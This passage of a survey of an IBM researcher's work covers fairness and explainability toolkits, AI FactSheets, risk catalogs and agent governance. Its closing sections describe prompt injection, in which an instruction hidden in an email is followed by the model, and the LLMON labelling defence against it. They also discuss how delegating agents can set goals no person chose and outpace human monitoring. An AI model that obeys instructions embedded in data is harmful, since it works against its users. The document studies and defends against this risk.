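Writing all those reasons is probably the main practical obstacle to TED. To reduce that work, the researchers trained a second model on the examples that had reasons, then used it to fill in the missing ones from each case's features and decision. With 90% of the reasons missing, accuracy fell only slightly for every algorithm except support vector machines. Even with 99% missing, the fall was moderate. The researchers suggested that the reasons may have been easy to learn because they followed logical rules. They left tests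 with reasons written by people to future work.

### AI Fairness 360

In September 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit that helps developers measure and reduce unwanted bias in data and models. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a first version with 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. The paper lists its 18 authors, including Hind, in alphabetical order and does not identify their individual contributions.

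One of the simplest metrics is the statistical parity difference. It compares how often two groups receive a favorable outcome:

P(favorable outcome | unprivileged group) − P(favorable outcome | privileged group)

Zero means that both groups receive the outcome equally often, and a negative number means that the privileged group receives it more often. The paper's example uses a standard census dataset, in which the favorable outcome is an income above $50,000 and the groups are women and men. The result for the training data is −0.1974, so the share of women with a high income is almost 20 percentage points lower than the share of men.

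A model trained on such data may learn to reproduce the gap. One remedy in the toolkit, called reweighing, gives some training examples more influence than others. To see how it works, take an invented dataset of 100 women and 100 men, in which 10 women and 30 men have high incomes. The difference is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. Overall, 20% of people have high incomes, so if income were unrelated to sex, there would be 20 in each group. Reweighing divides this expected number by the actual one:

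| Group | Income | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | High | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Women | Low | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |
| Men | High | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men | Low | 70 | 80 | 1.14 |

Each high-income woman now counts twice, and the weighted difference is zero. When Bellamy and colleagues applied weights learned from the census training data to separate test data, the difference shrank from −0.2021 to −0.0119. These figures describe the weighted data, so a developer still has to check the predictions of a model trained on it.

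Pre-processing methods, such as reweighing, change the data before training. In-processing methods change the training, for instance by penalizing a model if an adversary can work out a person's sex or race from its predictions. Post-processing methods change the predictions, and are the only option for a developer who cannot alter the data or the model.

The team compared the methods on three datasets, each split at random 25 times. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, also improved fairness but reduced accuracy significantly. When the model's predictions are least certain, this method gives favorable outcomes to the unprivileged group and unfavorable ones to the privileged group. Two other post-processing methods had little effect. Fairness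 scores varied much more between splits than accuracy scores did, especially on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, so a single test on a small dataset could easily mislead a developer.

Developers also have to decide which metric to use, and the metrics can conflict. In the invented dataset, a perfect model would predict a high income for exactly the 10 women and 30 men who have one. It would make no errors for either group, so it would be fair by any metric that compares error rates, but its statistical parity difference would still be −0.20. Bellamy and colleagues included many metrics because no single one suits every situation. They also wrote that the toolkit mainly covers the distribution of benefits and does not capture the full scope of fairness.

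The toolkit's many options made it harder to learn. In early designs of its web demonstration, users first had to choose a dataset, one or two attributes to check for bias, such as sex or race, and one of up to five metrics. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so the team cut the first step to a choice among three datasets. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), an outside study, notes that AIF360 is often praised for the breadth and depth of its coverage.

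### AI Explainability 360

A companion toolkit, AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), followed in August 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that different people need different kinds of explanation. The toolkit therefore offered eight methods, including TED, and a decision tree of questions for choosing among them, such as whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, and whether they want to understand one prediction or the model's overall behavior.

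For a bank that uses a model to assess loans, the answers lead to different methods:

- A loan officer checking one recommendation can use ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants. If earlier officers recorded their reasons, TED can give a reason in the same language.
- A rejected applicant needs to know what would have changed the result. The Contrastive Explanations Method looks for features that were enough to produce the decision and for others whose absence was necessary to it.
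- An executive interested in the model's general behavior can use ProfWeight, which draws on a complex neural network to improve a simpler model that people can read.

This arrangement partly answers the objection to TED, because a bank can use TED for its staff and another method to examine the model, though the reasons TED provides still need checking.

Two years later, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reported on the toolkit's effects. In one case, a chip manufacturer wanted to predict chip quality during etching and learn how to improve the process. ProfWeight improved a small decision tree's performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

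In another case, a model sorted customer complaints with almost 95% accuracy, but the company's IT division distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of the contrastive explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method. As with TED, though, an explanation can seem reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

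The report also covers the FICO competition, which supplied the rules for the first TED study. IBM's entry consisted of two rules with three conditions each, and was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best models of any kind. It won first place for the highest score in an empirical evaluation, in which FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the model's output. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This is stronger evidence than the customer cases, because an outside organization ran the test and the data scientists had to use the explanations rather than just approve of them. The toolkit's own developers selected and described the customer cases, and did not name the companies.

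### The toolkits in 2025 and 2026

IBM moved AIF360 to LF AI, a Linux Foundation organization for open-source AI, in July 2020, according to the project's LF AI page. That September, LF AI (2020) announced AIF360, AIX360 and a third IBM toolkit, for defending models against attacks, as incubation projects. IBM also built AIX360 into its commercial data platform.

Both toolkits remain available, but development has slowed. The release history in piwheels' *aif360* ends with version 0.6.1 of April 2024, and DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, showed no newer release in May 2026. Some work on the code continued. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* page for December 2025 records a change the month before, 210 open issues and 2,723 stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub.

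Version 0.3.0 of AIX360 added methods for time series and several new algorithms. The toolkit still includes TED, which runs on Python 3.10. However, PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page lists ProfWeight and the Contrastive Explanations Method under Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021. A user who wants TED for loan officers and contrastive explanations for applicants may therefore have to install the toolkit twice, once for each Python version.

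The project had 1,694 GitHub stars in May 2025, up from 923 in September 2021, and its last code change was three months old, according to ecosyste.ms' *Topic* listing. In April 2026, DepScope's *aix360* page listed 385 weekly downloads and a maintenance score of 0 out of 25. The download figure excludes people who use the methods through IBM's commercial products or install the code directly from GitHub.

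## AI FactSheets and the work on AI risk and governance

A developer can use AI Fairness 360 to measure a model's bias, but a company that buys an AI service from that developer may never learn the result. In August 2018, a month before IBM released the toolkit, Hind and six colleagues proposed that suppliers of AI services publish a standard account of how they built and tested each one. Hind is listed first on that version, but the names are in alphabetical order. The expanded paper, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), uses the document's new name in its title. Its 13 authors include Matthew Arnold, who had worked with Hind on Jalapeño.

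### A declaration for AI services

The idea for AI FactSheets comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier states that its product meets a standard and gives the evidence. Suppliers in telecommunications, transportation and other industries use these declarations, often voluntarily, and run the tests themselves. Certification is stricter. In the United States, for example, an approved laboratory must test children's products.

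Arnold and colleagues grouped their questions under purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models behind the service). They ask, for example, what the service is for, which datasets the supplier tested it on, whether anyone checked the data for bias, and how someone might attack or abuse the service. A supplier may answer "proprietary". It may add test results later but may not remove old ones, and a change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet.

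One of the paper's two sample FactSheets covers a fictitious fingerprint service. A lock sends the service a fingerprint and an identity number, and the service reports whether they match. At the setting where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common, each happens 3.7% of the time. At a setting strict enough to keep out every impostor in the test, the service rejects 12.4% of genuine attempts. The supplier says that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labor, and that it offers no redress to anyone harmed. The supplier tested the service for fairness on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and found no systematic differences.

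A construction company choosing locks would need this information as well as the accuracy figures. A test on office workers is poor evidence of how the service performs for manual laborers, so the company should run its own test or buy something else.

Other researchers had proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model, followed soon afterwards. A FactSheet describes the finished service, which may combine several models and datasets. A speech translation service, for instance, may use one model to recognize words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because safe parts can still make an unsafe system. IBM's researchers later wrote FactSheets for single models too, so the formats now overlap.

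One objection to FactSheets is that suppliers have a reason to make their own products look good. Arnold and colleagues agreed that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions. They wanted standards precise enough for customers to repeat the tests, which could avoid the burden of third-party testing. But no such standards existed, and they proposed that FactSheets be voluntary while the industry worked out what to include. A voluntary system lets the suppliers with the most to hide publish nothing. Arnold and colleagues expected customers to favor suppliers that published FactSheets, but had no evidence that customers would do so. They also thought outside certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses.

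### How to create a FactSheet

By 2020 the IBM team had created FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, for tasks that included translation, weather forecasting and predicting crop yields. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), by John Richards, David Piorkowski, Hind, Stephanie Houde and Aleksandra Mojsilović, sets out a method based on that experience. Richards and Piorkowski became regular co-authors of Hind's.

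Their main lesson was that "one size does not fit all". A validator, who checks a model before the company puts it to use, may need to know how the developers cleaned the data, while a business owner wants to know whether the model meets the company's needs. In a regulated industry, a FactSheet may run to more than a hundred pages. For a startup's text-analysis component, it may be little more than a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs. The team also found that developers struggle to imagine what readers need, and that readers may not know either until someone takes them through the question. The method therefore starts with conversations:

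1. Ask the people who will read the FactSheet what decisions they make and what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who build and test the model what facts they can supply, especially facts that nobody else knows.
3. Turn the answers into a template, which is a set of questions.
4. Fill in the template as a trial, to find its faults.
5. Have the people who did each part of the work fill it in for a real model.
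6. Ask readers to imagine doing their jobs with the result, and to identify anything missing, unnecessary or confusing.
7. Improve the template, and repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

Richards and colleagues use a model that detects objects in photographs to show how a FactSheet's contents depend on its reader. Their FactSheet for developers answers ten questions, including what the model is for, how accurate it is and when it performs poorly. They also imagine a city using the model to sort residents' photos of graffiti and broken glass and to send repair crews. The city's ethics board would need few details of the model's design. It would want to know whether a photo could be traced to the phone's owner, and whether the model misses damage on crowded streets, which could lead the city to send more crews to wealthier, less crowded areas.

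Richards and colleagues conceded that all this takes longer than having one person write a template, but argued that the organization would then face repeated questions, inadequate testing and avoidable risk. They suggested starting with one person in each role and a 30-minute conversation. Their argument was based on experience and plausible, but they gave no figures for the costs or the savings.

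### Testing the method in healthcare

In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind followed a healthcare AI organization that used the method on four models over three months. The team finished FactSheets for a model that helped Medicaid fraud investigators find relevant insurance policies and for one that predicted patients' risk of dying during a hospital stay. It had at least a first draft for each of the other two, which concerned surgical complications and the effect of social conditions on health. The researchers interviewed six people who created the FactSheets, one of them about two models, and ten who read the finished ones, for a total of 17 interviews.

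The creators had no training in user-centered design but were able to follow the method. They said in all seven of their interviews that it made documentation more consistent, and in five that it revealed new things to document, such as how mature a model was. One creator skipped the first step to save time, and the team then had to rewrite much of the FactSheet.

Each creator reported spending between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet, including meetings. The most common complaint was that it was hard to schedule time with readers. Later models took less work because the team could reuse the first template. These hours seem modest for a model that may influence medical care, but they don't include the readers' time.

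The readers rated the FactSheets highly for completeness, clarity and organization, among other qualities. Nine of the ten preferred them to earlier documentation, and the tenth already knew the existing documents for the model well. Even so, seven readers wanted more information, and their requests depended largely on their jobs:

| Reader | Some of the missing information |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Existing customers, prices, marketing materials |
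| Regulatory specialist | Known risks and what the team had done about them |
| Business analyst | What counts as a good or bad score |
| Researcher | Data sources, cleaning and limitations |
| Data scientist | Customer feedback and past evaluations |

This is good evidence that readers need different things from a FactSheet. It also suggests that a single FactSheet for everyone would become very long. Piorkowski and colleagues proposed tools that would let readers filter it.

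The study involved one organization and two finished FactSheets, and all three researchers had helped devise the method. The researchers measured people's opinions of the documents but did not test whether the facts were accurate or whether readers made better decisions with them. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a wider review of 37 documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies, was less encouraging. It found that practitioners often meet obstacles that keep documentation from achieving its goals.

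### Products, an award and a call for mandatory documentation

In January 2022, IBM announced AI Factsheets for its commercial data platform, Cloud Pak for Data. The tool automatically collects facts about a model throughout its life. This reduces the effort and makes figures harder to distort than if someone typed them in. But people still have to explain a model's purpose and describe any bias that a metric can't capture.

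FactSheets remained part of IBM's research and commercial work. The CV of Varshney (2026), Hind's colleague on the toolkits, lists an internal research award for FactSheets in 2023 and another in 2025 for contributions to watsonx.governance, IBM's AI governance product, and to open-source software. According to his IBM biography, Hind helped to launch commercial offerings including AI FactSheets and received an IBM Corporate Award for his work on trustworthy AI as a whole. The biography does not date the award, but it may well be the Corporate Technical Award for "Trustworthy AI" that Varshney received in 2021.

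In 2024 Hind and 12 co-authors went further than the original proposal for voluntary FactSheets. They wrote in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2024) that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells datasets, models or AI systems. Hind is listed fourth, and his co-authors include people who helped create datasheets, model cards and "nutrition labels" for datasets.

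CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. People should be able to compare documents, understand them and act on them, and someone should keep them up to date. These aims can conflict, because a standard format makes comparison easier but may leave out what matters most in a particular case. The most important figure for a system that looks for cancer in medical images may be the share of cancers it finds, while overall accuracy may be more useful for a spam filter. Full disclosure can also expose private data or trade secrets, and Chmielinski and colleagues expected regulators to decide what suppliers may withhold. They described documentation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

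### "Measure what matters"

FactSheets depend on people who know how a model was made, and a company that buys a model may have no access to those people. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), Piorkowski, Hind and Richards proposed an equivalent of a home inspection for such cases. Just as an inspector can find many of a house's faults without having watched the builders, an assessor could learn a good deal about a model by sending it inputs and examining the outputs, and more with access to the training data.

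They identified five kinds of risk that an assessor could measure: poor or uncertain performance, unfairness, leaks of private information, vulnerability to attack, and decisions that people can't explain. Explainability was the least developed of these, because researchers still needed ways to measure it. A good metric should give the same result whoever uses it, measure what it is supposed to measure, and improve when the model does. A difference between two scores should reflect a real difference in risk, and the metric should work for different types of model.

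This approach partly addresses the worry about suppliers describing themselves, because an outsider can do the testing. Piorkowski and colleagues noted that outside assessments are more objective but cost more and may expose proprietary information. They were also wary of combining the results into one score. News reports often say that a candidate is ahead in a poll when the lead is within the margin of error, and an AI risk score could lose its caveats in the same way. Standardizing the score is also difficult. Fairness to people is irrelevant to a model that finds manufacturing defects, but if assessors leave it out, they can no longer compare that model directly with others. The three left this problem open.

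Hind gave similar advice in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, writing "Don't measure what is easy, measure what matters". He also advised evaluators to know their concerns and who will use the results. Traditional software testers try to cover unusual "corner cases", but Hind described the problem with machine learning as testing these cases "w/o knowing the corners". He recommended focusing on risks such as bias, privacy and vulnerability to attack, and concluded that this required transparency. Under the heading "My passion", he listed AI FactSheets first, followed by IBM's open-source toolkits.

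### Which risks matter for which use?

Generative AI made it harder to decide what to measure, because a company can use the same language model to summarize contracts, answer customers or write jokes, while a bank's loan model is used for a single task. Generative AI also brings risks that IBM's earlier toolkits were not designed for, such as hallucination, in which a model produces false statements.

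The AI Risk Atlas, a catalog of these risks, began with a paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalog and a set of open-source tools called Risk Atlas Nexus. Its 20 authors, listed alphabetically, include Hind and Elizabeth Daly, who was first author of a related 2024 paper on governing AI according to its use. The atlas groups risks by where they arise: in a model's inputs (including its training data), while it is running, in its output, or outside the technology, as with effects on jobs. By October 2026 it also had a category for AI agents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

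Several organizations publish such catalogs, often with different names for the same risk. NIST, for example, uses "confabulation" for what the atlas calls hallucination. Risk Atlas Nexus links the entries so that a company can move between catalogs without starting again. It also links risks to possible remedies and uses a language model to suggest which risks apply to a planned use.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards, Hind and Jacquelyn Martino designed a way for people to identify the risks of using a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks. They argued that the use of a model should determine which risks matter. For example, hallucination is a serious problem in a summary of a legal contract but may not matter when someone is brainstorming a story.

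The team chose five risks from the atlas and asked five AI risk researchers, one of them an author, when each risk might arise. The panel identified 14 conditions, which the team turned into questions for people at three stages: when someone defines the use, when the company acquires a model, and when developers use it.

Their example is a chatbot for a tourist visitor center:

- The project's owner says that visitors will type their own questions and see the answers. A malicious visitor could therefore try to manipulate the chatbot, so the framework flags this risk.
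- A data scientist checks whether the model's supplier screened its training data for toxic content. If the documentation doesn't say, the authors would flag toxic output as well.
- Once the company has chosen a model, someone checks that its license allows this use.

Reviewers then decide which of the flagged risks are relevant. Treating missing information as a warning gives suppliers a reason to document their models, an incentive the first FactSheets proposal had left to the market. However, it could produce long lists of warnings, because suppliers of foundation models often disclose little. Piorkowski and colleagues' initial design covered only five risks and left out social effects that are hard to trace to one part of a system, such as those on jobs and the environment.

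### Agents and prompts

An AI agent uses tools and takes actions to complete a task, and several agents may work together. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argued that testing each model separately can underestimate the abilities and risks of a group of agents. Hind is listed ninth of the paper's 14 authors, all IBM researchers.

They define agency as a system's ability to choose actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat chooses actions but does not adapt, so it doesn't qualify. A group of agents may have more agency than any of its members. If a person gives an agent a task and the agent assigns part of the work to a second agent, each only chooses how to reach a goal it has received, but together they have also set a new goal that no person specified.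 As the chain of delegation grows, the original instructions constrain each step less.

AI agents work too fast for people to check every step, and using another agent as the monitor raises the same problem. Miehling and colleagues suggested borrowing from the economics of contracts, which deals with who gets to decide in situations an agreement doesn't cover. Agents might make urgent or routine decisions, while people keep those that are irreversible or require value judgments. Even then, many small decisions could add up to a large risk, and the researchers left open how to detect this.

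The argument about delegation is convincing given its assumptions. The paper also suggests that causal reasoning and awareness of one's own errors could emerge from interaction among simple agents. This claim is more speculative because it relies on analogies with psychology and neuroscience, and the authors ran no experiments to test it. They stressed that they were not calling for ever more agentic systems.

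*LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a more technical approach to prompt injection, one of the risks in the visitor-center example. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one string of text. If someone asks it to suggest a title for an email that contains an instruction, the model may follow that instruction instead. The paper proposes a markup language, pronounced "lemon", that labels each piece of text, for example as an instruction or as data. Users can also name the pieces, so a prompt can specify which instruction to carry out on which document.

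The labels give no protection unless something enforces them. Hind and colleagues therefore described how developers could use them in training a model and in the software that runs it, which could be set to act only on content marked as an instruction. They compared this to how an operating system separates a program's code from its data, and likened the labels to types in programming languages, which compilers use to check programs and generate code. In tests, accuracy rose by 74.2 percentage points when they used the labels in training and by 29.3 points when they used them in the software. They described this evidence as preliminary, and it covers only one test of each approach.
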